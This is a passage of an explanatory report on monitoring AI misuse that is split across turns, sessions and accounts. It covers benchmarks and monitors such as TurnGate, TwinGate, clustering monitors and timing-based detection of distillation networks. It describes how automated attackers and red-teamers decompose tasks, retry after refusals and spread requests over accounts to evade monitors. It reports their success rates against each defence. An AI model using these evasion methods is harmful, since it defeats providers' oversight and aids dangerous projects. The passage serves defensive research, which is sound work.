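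Timing was much worse than recall, and nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and that one conversation contained nothing harmful before the flag. Some of the early flags are less serious than they appear in the table, because the monitor that judges intent often flags the user's request just before the agent acts on it. A provider might also prefer stopping a conversation too early to stopping it too late. But innocent people's conversations can begin with the same preparatory steps, and a monitor that acts on those steps will stop them too.

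The researchers also made copies of the harmful conversations, changed so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models they tried, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. Blocking such a conversation achieves nothing, because the agent has already refused, but the attempt may help a provider decide whether to trust the account.

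These figures come from made-up conversations in which a model marked where the harm began. When a second model labelled 40 of the conversations, it chose the same message as the first 67.5% of the time. The researchers caution that good scores on the benchmark don't measure how well the monitor handles an adversary who deliberately works around it. A 10% false positive rate would also be far too high for blocking ordinary traffic.

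Rereading takes more computation as a conversation grows. With seven messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads everything after each message processes 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 message-lengths of text, while one that checks each message alone processes seven. With 100 messages, rereading brings the total to 5,050. Software can reuse some of the earlier computation, and a small model needs less computation for each reading, which is why Chen and colleagues looked for lightweight monitors.

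### Stopping the reply that completes the task

A monitor could avoid early interruptions by letting the conversation run until one more reply would give the user everything the harmful project needs. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor called TurnGate to find that reply. It reads the conversation so far, the new question and the model's draft answer, and then either releases the draft or replaces it with a refusal. The right moment to block is

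t* = the first turn t at which (history + question t + draft reply t) is sufficient for the harmful goal.

In the salary example, the first average is not enough to work out the newcomer's salary. The second completes the calculation, so t* is 2. The value of t* depends on the replies as well as the questions. If the database answered the second question with "between 50 and 60", the questioner would know only that the newcomer's salary was somewhere from 60 to 100. A monitor that reads only the questions cannot distinguish these two cases.

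To train TurnGate, the researchers used an automated attacker that pursues a harmful goal through innocent-looking questions and tries another route when an answer doesn't help. They produced 8,000 harmful and 8,000 innocent conversations from 400 starting points of each kind in chemistry and cybersecurity. The innocent conversations share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, first on labelled turns and then by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for releasing harmless replies and blocking the reply that would complete the harmful goal, and penalised it for blocking too early, too late or in an innocent conversation.

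| Monitor | Innocent conversations blocked | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at the completing reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | 10.2% | 83.1% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
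| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

TurnGate stops about 82% of the harmful conversations in time, half of them earlier than necessary. It wrongly blocks about one innocent conversation in six. Among 1,000 innocent conversations of this kind and ten harmful ones, it would block 166 innocent ones and about eight harmful ones. The rate of wrongful blocks would presumably be lower for ordinary customers, who don't talk like chemists or security testers, but most of the mistakes would affect people in those professions.

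The sequential monitor, which follows Chen and colleagues' design, does far worse here than similar monitors did on DecomposedHarm. The choice of innocent conversations probably matters more than the reason Shen and colleagues give, which is that the monitor reads only the user's questions. It is much harder to distinguish an attacker from somebody who uses the same technical terms for an innocent purpose. Reading only the questions can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues' prompts also ignored the agent's replies and still reached 95% recall on DecomposedHarm.

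TurnGate also needs training examples from each field it protects. A version trained and tested on chemistry missed 11.8% of the harmful conversations and blocked 2.6% of the innocent ones. The same version missed 50.3% of the harmful cybersecurity conversations. A version trained on cybersecurity missed 41.2% of the harmful chemistry conversations and blocked 26.1% of the innocent ones.

Persistence helps the attacker too. When the automated attacker could respond to TurnGate's refusals, it succeeded 26% of the time after one round of five attempts, and nearly 68% of the time after five rounds. The other defences did worse. But the test imposed no penalty for repeated blocks, whereas a real provider could notice that its monitor kept blocking requests from one account.

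*THRD* (2026) evaluates each reply only after the user has received it, and uses the result when judging the next turn. The reasoning is that one partly helpful reply rarely completes a harmful project. That is sensible for jailbreaks that escalate gradually, but when a project is split across requests, one reply does complete it, and this design would release that reply before evaluating it.

According to *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), *THRD* also merges its judgements into a single score in which older evidence counts for less. *Cognitive Firewall* cites an analysis showing that averaging the risk of each turn cannot be enough. For example, if a request is split into five pieces that each have a risk score of 0.1, the average is 0.1 whether or not the pieces combine into something harmful. *Cognitive Firewall* checks intent, context and consistency separately instead of merging them, and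 blocks the request if any one check fails.

### Remembering the most suspicious requests

*TwinGate* (2026) describes Chen and colleagues' monitor as tracking requests within a continuous session. A person can defeat this kind of monitor by starting a new conversation. To catch a project spread over weeks, a provider has to look at the account's whole history.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who sought remote jobs under false identities and used AI for cover letters and interview answers. Each request looked like one from an honest applicant, and the provider had to compare many conversations to notice the scheme.

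The obvious method is to read the user's most recent requests, but a classifier can take in only a limited number, fewer than 100 in their tests. Anything older disappears, however suspicious it was. Their alternative, which they tested on the BSD questions described earlier, selects requests by suspicion instead of age:

1. A version of Llama Guard that the researchers had trained on split requests gives each prompt a harm score.
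2. The system keeps the 30 highest-scoring prompts from the user's whole history, or all of them if there are fewer than 30.
3. When a new request arrives, a model reads the kept prompts together, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or innocent.
4. If the label is harmful, the system refuses the user's further requests.

An early suspicious prompt stays on the list until there are 30 prompts more suspicious than it. This requires little extra storage or computation, since the system stores only a short list and makes one more model call.

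The researchers simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. They took the harmful prompts from attacks on BSD questions and the innocent ones from ordinary WMDP questions. With Llama-3-70B, a general model, as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With Llama Guard, which is smaller and specially trained, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The researchers attribute Llama-3-70B's larger gain from reading thirty prompts together to its greater ability to reason over examples in its input. Large amounts of innocent traffic in a harmful user's history still raised the false positive rate considerably with either judge.

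An AUC of 0.86 means the monitor ranks an innocent user above a harmful one in 14% of random pairs. That is useful for deciding which accounts to examine first, but too inaccurate for automatic bans. Because the simulated histories were random samples of prompts, the test shows whether a model can detect an accumulation of suspicious requests, but gives little evidence about whether it can detect that six particular requests belong to one plan.

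Both judges date from 2024, so a current model would probably do better. Newer evidence also suggests that keeping a record of suspicion works better than supplying more text. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an AI agent spread a covert task over several code submissions. A monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught the task, while monitors that only received more of the history missed it.

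Detecting such misuse requires the provider to keep the request history and know whose it is. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists abuse spread over several requests among Anthropic's reasons for retaining data. Sun and colleagues point out that the good results for stateful monitors came from tests where the monitor could read the full history containing the attacker's requests.

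### What providers do with suspicious accounts

Providers' documents treat split requests as a problem across an account as well as within a single conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that someone may spread a harmful project over several sessions, accounts, products and tools, with each step acceptable by itself. For cybersecurity, the company says it assesses the risk of the whole operation or campaign.

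OpenAI expects that an attacker misusing its models in biology would need repeated help, tailored to each problem, over many steps. Refusals, blocks and bans can then interrupt the work at several points, so OpenAI worries less about one response that slips past a single safeguard. This reasoning is plausible for a long laboratory project, but these measures offer less protection when an attacker lacks only one or two answers.

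When an account reaches certain risk thresholds, an automated system, or in some cases a person, may review it in more depth. OpenAI also acts against dual-use activity if it finds signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. The pattern might be repeated attempts to chain exploits in cybersecurity, or repeated requests in biology for practical assistance that the company's policy prohibits. OpenAI doesn't describe a fixed number of strikes, and the thresholds vary by product and will change over time.

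OpenAI may respond with anything from extra monitoring to a ban. It may tighten the blocking rules for the account, withdraw its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or invite the user to apply for vetted access. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a stricter refusal policy that it can switch on for higher-risk accounts. In cybersecurity, this policy excludes most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows. OpenAI also gives the monitors for these accounts more context. A provider can therefore respond to moderate suspicion without cutting someone off, though an innocent user who triggers the stricter policy still loses useful help.

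Even when requests come from a single account, they can be hard to review together. Astra has a separate monitor that checks for agents exceeding their instructions. OpenAI says it cannot connect some requests from customers' software because they carry no lasting conversation identifier. A business account may also serve thousands of people. OpenAI lets these businesses attach a safety identifier to each request so that OpenAI can act against one end user without shutting down the whole application.

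Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) similarly says the company may warn users, suspend them or terminate their access. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company combines its own detection systems with user reports for the services that European rules cover. An automated alert may be only the start of a human investigation, as in the 2025 espionage campaign.

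In describing their account enforcement, neither company says what share of split projects it catches or how many of the accounts it restricts belong to innocent people. The research benchmarks measure both kinds of error, but on invented users. Nobody outside the companies can therefore tell whether real account reviews do better or worse than the monitors in the benchmarks.

### Why specialists resemble attackers

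Like attackers, security testers break into systems, extend their access and write working exploits, but they are paid to do it so that the owner can fix the weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that this work is routine for the profession, and that it carries a high risk because testers design it to imitate malicious activity. Defenders regularly use even some of the techniques on the company's list of prohibited uses, such as evading security software.

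Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 have a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that they block in order to let fewer dangerous ones through. The company deliberately made this margin wider than for earlier models, accepting more mistaken blocks. A tester's requests will often fall within it. If a provider counts those blocks against the account, it treats the results of a cautious rule for single requests as evidence of the user's bad character.

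Looking at more conversations doesn't necessarily correct the error. Suppose a chemist has ten innocent conversations of the kind on which TurnGate was wrong 16.6% of the time. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one block would be

1 − 0.834¹⁰ ≈ 84%.

If errors were independent, waiting for four blocks before acting against the account would reduce the chance of a wrongful penalty to about 7%. But they won't be, because whatever made the first conversation look suspicious, such as its vocabulary or subject, will probably recur in the other nine, so the same chemist may be blocked every time. An attacker who needs help with only one short project may never reach four blocks. A strike system therefore works best against persistent attackers, and busy specialists are the most likely to be penalized by mistake.

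The BSD defence's list of most suspicious prompts could make this worse. If a security tester has sent 400 requests, 370 of them about writing reports and repairing flaws, the judge reads only the 30 that look most like an attack. A message that mentions the client's written permission would probably get a low harm score and drop off the list, even though a human reviewer would want to read it.

### What appeals and context can correct

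An appeal lets a person supply facts that the requests did not contain, such as an employer's name or a contract that authorises a test. A reviewer can check these facts, which makes an appeal more useful than a claim made to the model in passing. OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool" and admits that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. Its main remedy is to vet defenders through its access programmes.

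Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. In the same period it received 52,000 appeals, about one for every 28 bans, and reversed 1,700 bans, about one for every 31 appeals. The small number of reversals doesn't show that almost every ban was correct, because some people who lost an account by mistake will have gone to a competitor instead of appealing. The figures also cover all kinds of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, and give no separate count for biology or cybersecurity.

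A provider can help more people by correcting the rule that produced the mistakes. In August 2026, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology-related requests went to a less capable model. The change mainly helps with everyday health and educational questions, such as what a laboratory result means. It benefits people who would never have appealed, and it should also leave fewer false alarms in the histories that account reviewers read.

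Specialists whose work looks like an attack will gain less from better rules of this kind, because the text of their requests may never be enough to clear them. Timing also matters for them. A defender who loses access while fixing a flaw that attackers are already using needs it back within hours, so an appeal that succeeds the following week is too late.

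## Can requests from different accounts be connected?

Requests from different accounts can be connected if the accounts have enough in common, such as similar requests, a shared payment method or coordinated timing. Large operations usually leave some of this evidence, but someone who needs only a few answers may leave very little. In tests, a monitor that compared requests from all accounts caught only moderately more split attacks than one that checked each conversation separately.

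### Grouping similar requests from all users

The online stateful monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built relies on the pieces of an attack resembling one another, even when each piece comes from a different account. Agents working on parts of the same break-in may, for example, all deal with the same program. The monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the current conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
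2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, called a vector. Conversations about similar things get similar vectors.
3. The system compares the new vector with the average vector of each existing cluster. It puts the conversation in the closest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. The cluster keeps its suspicious conversations, ranked by score and without duplicates.
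5. A judging model steps in if the new request is fairly suspicious by itself, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set threshold. It reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier conversations, then allows or refuses it.

Suppose the threshold is 2 for the sum of the five highest scores in a cluster. Five conversations that score 0.45 each might all pass an ordinary monitor, but their sum is 2.25, so the judging model reads them. The cluster must also contain several conversations above a minimum score, so one alarming conversation can't make a whole cluster look suspicious.

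Clusters also save time. If a million earlier conversations form 5,000 clusters, the system makes 5,000 comparisons for each new request instead of a million. The judging model is the slow step, but few requests reach it, so the extra delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

### Testing it on distributed attacks

The attacks used ten hard problems from Cybench, a collection of hacking-competition tasks. The coordinating model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of them alone. When it directed ten GPT-5.2 agents that could not see the full task, it solved 40%. Disguising the subtasks as ordinary engineering work reduced this only slightly, to 36.7%. Using twenty agents lowered the success rate to 20%, so more splitting did not always help.

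These figures measure what a weak model gains from stronger agents, but they provide little evidence about refusals. On a similar set of twelve tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 44% when asked directly, so it evidently attempted many of them rather than refusing. The researchers treated competition tasks as forbidden only for the experiment. The gain also depended on the coordinator being weak. GLM-5, a stronger model, solved 90% of the ten tasks both alone and when directing disguised agents.

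In a first comparison, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack carried out in one conversation, but only about 20% of the distributed ones. The distributed agents could take more than twice as many actions before the monitor noticed them, often enough to complete most of a break-in.

For the main test, the researchers mixed 50 distributed attacks into innocent traffic from coding agents and web assistants.

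| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Innocent conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the 1.47% false positive rate, the stateful monitor caught about 33 of the 50 attacks, and the standard monitor caught 27 or 28. Each would also block about 400 of the 27,200 innocent conversations. The benefit is clearer when the provider wants to catch 85% of attacks, because the stateful monitor then blocks fewer than half as many innocent conversations as the standard monitor. It also detects attacks sooner. In the slowest cases (the 99th percentile), attackers took about 25 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37 under the standard monitor.

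Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows, and a real provider probably has far more than 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one. The innocent users in the test were also mostly programmers and people using web assistants. Security testers, whose benign requests resemble the harmful ones, would probably set off more false alarms. But both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and a current model might judge the same evidence better.

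### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs.

In the exercise, the monitor sometimes put pieces of one attack into neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. It also kept ambiguous conversations for so long that false positives rose. The researchers changed it to consult several related clusters at once and to give the judging model only the most suspicious evidence.

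The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which red-teamers tried to mislead the judging model, and all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation. It also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, which the team had not designed it to do. People working on a jailbreak tend to try many variants, which end up in the same cluster even under different user IDs. The monitor flagged an attacker's next request more often the more related activity the attacker had left in other sessions.

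Persistence therefore worked against these attackers, whereas it helped the automated attacker in the TurnGate tests, where repeated blocks carried no penalty. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues accept, however, that the defender's advantage is limited, because an attacker who works hard to disguise their tasks can still hide evidence and partly complete them.

### Linking requests by purpose

Grouping requests by similarity fails when the parts of a project have little in common. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of someone building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary embedding model would place these questions far apart. Two research teams have trained models to place requests close together when they serve the same goal.

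*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues) assumes that the provider has no information about who sent a request. Its model was trained to place the pieces of each harmful project close to one another and to a statement of the whole project, and away from innocent requests. The researchers didn't train it to group innocent requests together, because that would have put very different kinds of ordinary use in the same region.

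An unmodified model first checks whether each new request nearly repeats an earlier one. If it does, the system reuses the earlier decision, because many innocent people ask almost the same question and the trained model might mistake their requests for an attack. If it doesn't, the trained model looks for an earlier request that seems to serve the same harmful goal, and the system blocks the new request if the match is close enough.

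The researchers also tried requiring two or three matches, while keeping false positives below 0.2% of innocent requests:

| Earlier matches required | Harmful projects caught | Average position of the first blocked piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

If the system acts after one match, the attackers it catches have already received an average of 1.65 answers. Waiting for more matches gives attackers more answers and catches fewer projects, since some end before enough matches accumulate. But one match is weak evidence against a person. The system has no information about who sent each request, so it can block someone because of a stranger's question.

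The researchers also attacked TwinGate with an automated method that keeps trying new ways to split a task. Its success rate was about 99% with no defence and 9% against TwinGate. When the attacker knew exactly how TwinGate worked, the rate rose to at most 18%. Failed attempts stay in TwinGate's memory and make later pieces of the same project easier to recognise, which also hindered the red-teamers.

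Memory is also a practical limit. One 40-gigabyte graphics processor could hold about six million requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at the 1,000 requests per second used in a stress test. Merging similar requests let the system work nearly as well with room for only a quarter of the traffic, and a provider can buy more storage. But connecting questions asked weeks apart would still require an enormous memory. The low false positive rate was also measured on general-purpose questions and tasks, so it doesn't measure how often TwinGate would block specialists who need the same help as an attacker.

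### Retrieving related questions for a judge

Liao and colleagues built a system that searches a store of earlier questions for those most likely to serve the same goal as a new one. A language model then reads them together and makes the final decision. The search model has only 22 million parameters, but it found related questions better than general embedding models more than 25 times its size. When the researchers reworded the questions, its ten best matches included 65% of the other questions from the same project, compared with 59% for the best general model.

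The judge, Qwen3-8B, recognised 52% of the harmful cases with one retrieved question and 74% with five. When it judged a case harmful, it was correct about 91% of the time with either number of questions. That percentage would be much lower in real traffic, because every question in this test came from a split task and many of those tasks were harmful.

Next, the researchers hid the pieces among 50,000 questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The search model's top match belonged to the right project 95.7% of the time, so a large amount of unrelated traffic had little effect on accuracy. When they added five questions per piece that looked similar but had a different purpose, the figure fell to 77.2%. In the hardest version of the test, the five search models they compared found the right project for 88–96% of the innocent pieces but only 51–62% of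 the harmful ones.

This is a serious weakness, because matched benign requests are similar-looking questions with a different purpose. A larger store of old questions also gives the judge more chances to combine unrelated ones into something that looks sinister. Liao and colleagues therefore describe their method as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence.

### Connecting sessions through shared files and addresses

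Agents leave evidence that ordinary chats don't, because they open files, visit web addresses and run programs. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) uses these traces to connect a user's sessions. It recreates 24 cyber campaigns from public reports, including the 2025 espionage campaign, and splits each into four to sixteen pieces. Outside investigators had directly observed attackers using language models in only 13 of the 24.

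Their detector draws a graph in which each point is one action by an agent. It links actions that follow one another in a session, and actions in different sessions that involve the same file, web address or computer. A common item, such as a standard temporary folder, counts for less than an oddly named file because unrelated sessions are more likely to share it. The detector joins strongly linked actions into chains, and a classifier scores the actions in each chain.

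The researchers report F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct) and range from 0 to 1. Seven classifiers scored between 0.88 and 0.96 across all campaigns together. Scores for single campaigns varied widely. The best classifier scored 0.81 on the espionage campaign but 0.06 on a campaign with only 16 pieces in its original version.

The score is low mostly because of the base rate. For each campaign, the researchers compared its harmful actions with all the innocent actions in the test, so false flags easily outnumbered correct ones when the campaign was small. If the classifier had caught every action in the smallest campaign, a score of 0.063 would mean about 3% of its flags were correct. The classifier's accuracy was 95% because nearly all the actions were innocent and it labelled most of those correctly.

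Even the high scores may be too optimistic. Claude wrote the innocent sessions, and Mehta and colleagues warn that these may differ from the attacks in ways they did not measure. In an early version, the innocent sessions had no connection to one another, and the detector could very easily tell them from attacks. Three simpler classifiers did nearly as well as the graph networks, and the best was three to five points behind. The detector also needs a record of completed actions, so it is better suited to investigating past activity than to deciding whether to answer a request.

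These systems can't be ranked by their scores, because Brown, Bhargav and colleagues counted attacks, Liao and colleagues counted questions, and Mehta and colleagues counted single actions. All of them also tested on traffic containing far more harm than a provider would see. Even *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a benchmark that deliberately makes attacks sparse, has 109 attack messages in about 1,100 sessions. Of the four systems, the online monitor has the most convincing evidence for use on live traffic, because six people spent two months attacking it and its innocent conversations did not come from a model imitating users for the test.

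### The largest real test: networks that copy a model

Providers have had much more practice finding coordinated accounts in cases of illicit distillation than in split attacks. A company that wants to train its own model on a rival's answers needs a large number of answers, so it spreads its requests over many accounts to avoid limits and bans.

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic disclosed campaigns that had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. Anthropic said the signs that accounts belonged together included identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

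Anthropic's September 2026 report describes further campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers. It gives these figures for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
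| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The account numbers don't always cover the same period as the exchanges, but they show two patterns. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account on average. Its software also added the same instruction to each request. Accounts like these are easy to notice even when each is examined separately.

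Moonshot's accounts were much less active. Anthropic says that the company secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. Over ten days, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Many ordinary customers send more than that, and ordinary people had written these questions.

Anthropic looks for irregular activity and for technical data that ties accounts to proxy services, which resell access to its models. It then tries to attribute a group of accounts to one organisation so that it can act against them together. It also uses classifiers to look for attempts to extract a model's abilities. Khilar cites a provider's report that such classifiers have banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of an account joining a campaign, with a false positive rate below 0.1%.

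Finding a network of accounts doesn't necessarily stop its owner. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the company quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of these accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same proxy services.

Evidence about a network connection may identify the reseller but not the customer behind a particular request. In another case in the report, Anthropic found that an account used the same proxies as a banned group of accounts. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using that account, and one of them drafted a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A provider that treats all the requests from such an account as one person's work may mistake strangers' unrelated questions for parts of a single project.

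### What the questions reveal

If payment and network data don't connect the accounts, a provider can still examine the content of the requests. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how much that content reveals. Khilar used real WildChat conversations as the innocent traffic, treating each IP address as one account, and added 50 accounts that were working together.

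The detector summarises the topics of each account's requests during a week and compares them with the previous four weeks of traffic. It looks for a group of accounts whose topics all differ from normal in the same direction, and raises an alarm if the group stands out more than the most unusual groups did in past weeks.

Khilar fixed the design, then tested it on 17 weeks of data not used to build it. The detectors caught simple campaigns, which sent questions from a public mathematics collection, in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none of these campaigns. When half of each campaign's requests were ordinary, the best detector still caught the campaigns in 50–96% of weeks, depending on the setup.

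Three results limit what a provider can expect from this method:

- The 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in the tests behind these results. When colluding accounts made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. Among 100,000 accounts, 50 would be 0.05%.
- The detector finds coordinated interests, which may be innocent. When a few accounts worked through a standard mathematics test, as a customer comparing models might, one version raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks.
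- A company that forwards its customers' questions may produce the same mix of topics as any other group of users. Khilar did not simulate this, but if the mix really is the same, no test of content can separate the two.

Avoiding detection did make the campaigns less effective. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each campaign would have collected. The campaigns that escaped every detector improved the model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did, because many of their requests produced nothing useful for training. The experiment used one small model and one mathematics test, so the percentage may be very different for other models or tasks.

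### What timing adds

Khilar's November study uses only when each request arrived and when its answer finished, not the content of either. Software that runs a large campaign has to choose which account sends the next request, and those choices can leave a pattern in the timing.

Imagine eight programs sharing 40 accounts. Each program sends a request, waits for the answer, and then sends another from a randomly chosen account. There are never more than eight requests in progress, and when one account falls idle, another soon becomes busy. Forty independent customers have no reason to take turns like this. Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

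R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for each account

Independent accounts give an R of about 1. If each of the eight programs is busy 80% of the time, the numerator is 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28 and the denominator is about 6.27, so R is about 0.2. The total is therefore much steadier than it would be if the accounts were independent.

The method works best when the provider already knows some of the accounts in a group. On a test system with 742 accounts, it was given 20% of a group's accounts and 20 minutes of data. It ranked the group's other members above unrelated accounts 92–100% of the time for four kinds of group, and 64–81% of the time for several others. Khilar also added artificial groups to records from a real AI service with up to 3,069 active accounts, and the results were similarly good. But without any known accounts, the method missed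 some of these artificial groups.

One of the four kinds that the method recognised so well was a legitimate company sharing its work among ten accounts. The detector could not distinguish this company from an attacker. Timing can show that accounts use the same software, but not what the software is for. Some arrangements also produce the same timing as independent customers, so the method can't detect them.

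Both studies suggest that each kind of evidence is most useful for extending a list of accounts begun with another kind. In the October study, almost every account in the group that one detector flagged was colluding, but the group included only 12–31% of the colluding accounts. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, comparing topics recovered 96–100% of the whole campaign, although this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. A shared payment card could supply such a starting list. Both studies assume that the provider has no payment or network data, so neither measures how well those data work, and Anthropic doesn't publish error rates for them.

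### Why a dangerous project is harder to find

Copying a model and splitting a dangerous project both involve requests that look acceptable one at a time, and they can lead to similar harm. Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even if few of those answers concern biology or hacking. The copy also lacks the original's safeguards.

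Distillation leaves much more evidence than misuse split into a few requests. It needs thousands or millions of answers and software to collect them, which is why the accounts share instructions, timing and suppliers. The tasks that Sun and colleagues assembled needed about four pieces each. A person can type four questions by hand, which leaves no software pattern and adds too few requests to affect traffic statistics.

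The provider also has less time to respond. A ban halfway through a distillation campaign removes much of the campaign's value, because each further answer would have improved the copy. However, someone who needs only four answers may have them all before a weekly analysis runs.

The methods that expose distillation networks should also work reasonably well against large cyberattacks like that of the 2025 espionage group, which used automated software to make thousands of requests from several accounts. They are much less effective against a patient person with a few accounts. A reused payment card or network address may be the only link between those accounts, and without one, the provider sees just a few questions that innocent people also ask.

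## What limits detection when accounts cannot be linked?

If a provider cannot link an attacker's accounts, it cannot reliably tell a split attack from several innocent people who each want one piece. It can still stop the attack by withholding a piece, but this also turns away innocent people who ask for it. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues calculated the smallest number of innocent requests that any monitor must block. Their proof holds under its assumptions, but nobody knows how often real attacks meet them.

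### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose three accounts each put one question to the pay database from the first section. Two ask for the averages that together reveal the newcomer's salary, and the third asks for the name of the newest member. This could have happened in at least two ways:

- Three employees asked, one for a budget, one for a study of pay rises and one to organise a welcome lunch. None of them sees the others' answers.
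- One nosy colleague holds all three accounts and now knows that a named newcomer earns 80.

In both worlds, the database records the same questions from the same accounts in the same order. The worlds differ only in what happens to the answers afterwards, which the database does not record.

Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor can avoid this problem. Suppose any given monitor runs in both worlds, with the same random numbers if it uses any. The first request is the same in both, so the monitor makes the same decision. The second request and the record so far are then also the same, so the second decision is too, and so on to the end. If the monitor allows all three answers, the attacker succeeds in one world and nothing bad happens in the other. If it blocks one, it stops the attacker in one world and turns away an innocent employee in the other, and the provider never finds out which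 it did.

More sophisticated analysis of the requests doesn't help. A provider could draft the answers before deciding, or examine the model's internal activity as it reads each request. But the requests are the same in both worlds, so anything calculated from them would be the same too. To tell the worlds apart, the provider needs other information, such as evidence of who owns the accounts or what people did with the answers.

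By this argument, a monitor cannot be certain which of the two worlds it is in, but one may be more likely than the other. Three new accounts that ask for the three pieces within a minute are more likely to have one owner than three long-standing accounts that ask over a month. A monitor can act on such odds, so to calculate a minimum cost, Sun and colleagues add the stronger assumption that nothing in the records makes any one request for a piece more likely than another to be the attacker's.

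### The cost of stopping a single attempt

An attacker needs every piece of a task, so the provider has to withhold only one. It does the least damage by withholding the piece that the fewest innocent people want. Suppose ten innocent people and one attacker ask for that piece, and the provider cannot tell which request is the attacker's. To block the attacker's request with probability r, it has to block every request with probability r, so it wrongly blocks 10r requests on average.

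Now suppose the provider wants to protect three tasks, and the cheapest pieces to block have 10, 20 and 30 matched benign requests. Giving every task the same protection costs 10r + 20r + 30r = 60r wrongful blocks. If B is the average number of matched benign requests that the provider blocks, and D is the sum over the tasks (here 60), then r can be at most B/D. This gives the bound:

attack success ≥ max(0, 1 − B/D)

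If the provider blocks 15 innocent requests, the attack success rate falls only to 1 − 15/60, or 75%. To stop the attacks completely, it has to block all 60.

The bound applies to an attacker who tries each piece once, and it concerns the task on which the attacker does best. A provider can achieve it with a single random draw that has a one in four chance of blocking the chosen piece of all three tasks and otherwise blocks nothing. A separate draw for each task would block the same number of requests on average, but an attacker who tried all three tasks would then succeed at least once about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³), compared with 75% for the single draw.

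A provider that cares only about average attack success can lower it further by first protecting the tasks that need the fewest blocks. Fifteen blocks give the first task full protection and the second a quarter of full protection, which lowers the average to 58% but leaves the third task unprotected.

The calculation assumes that the provider has a complete list of dangerous tasks and can tell exactly which piece each request supplies, so a real monitor should do worse.

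### When innocent users are recognisable

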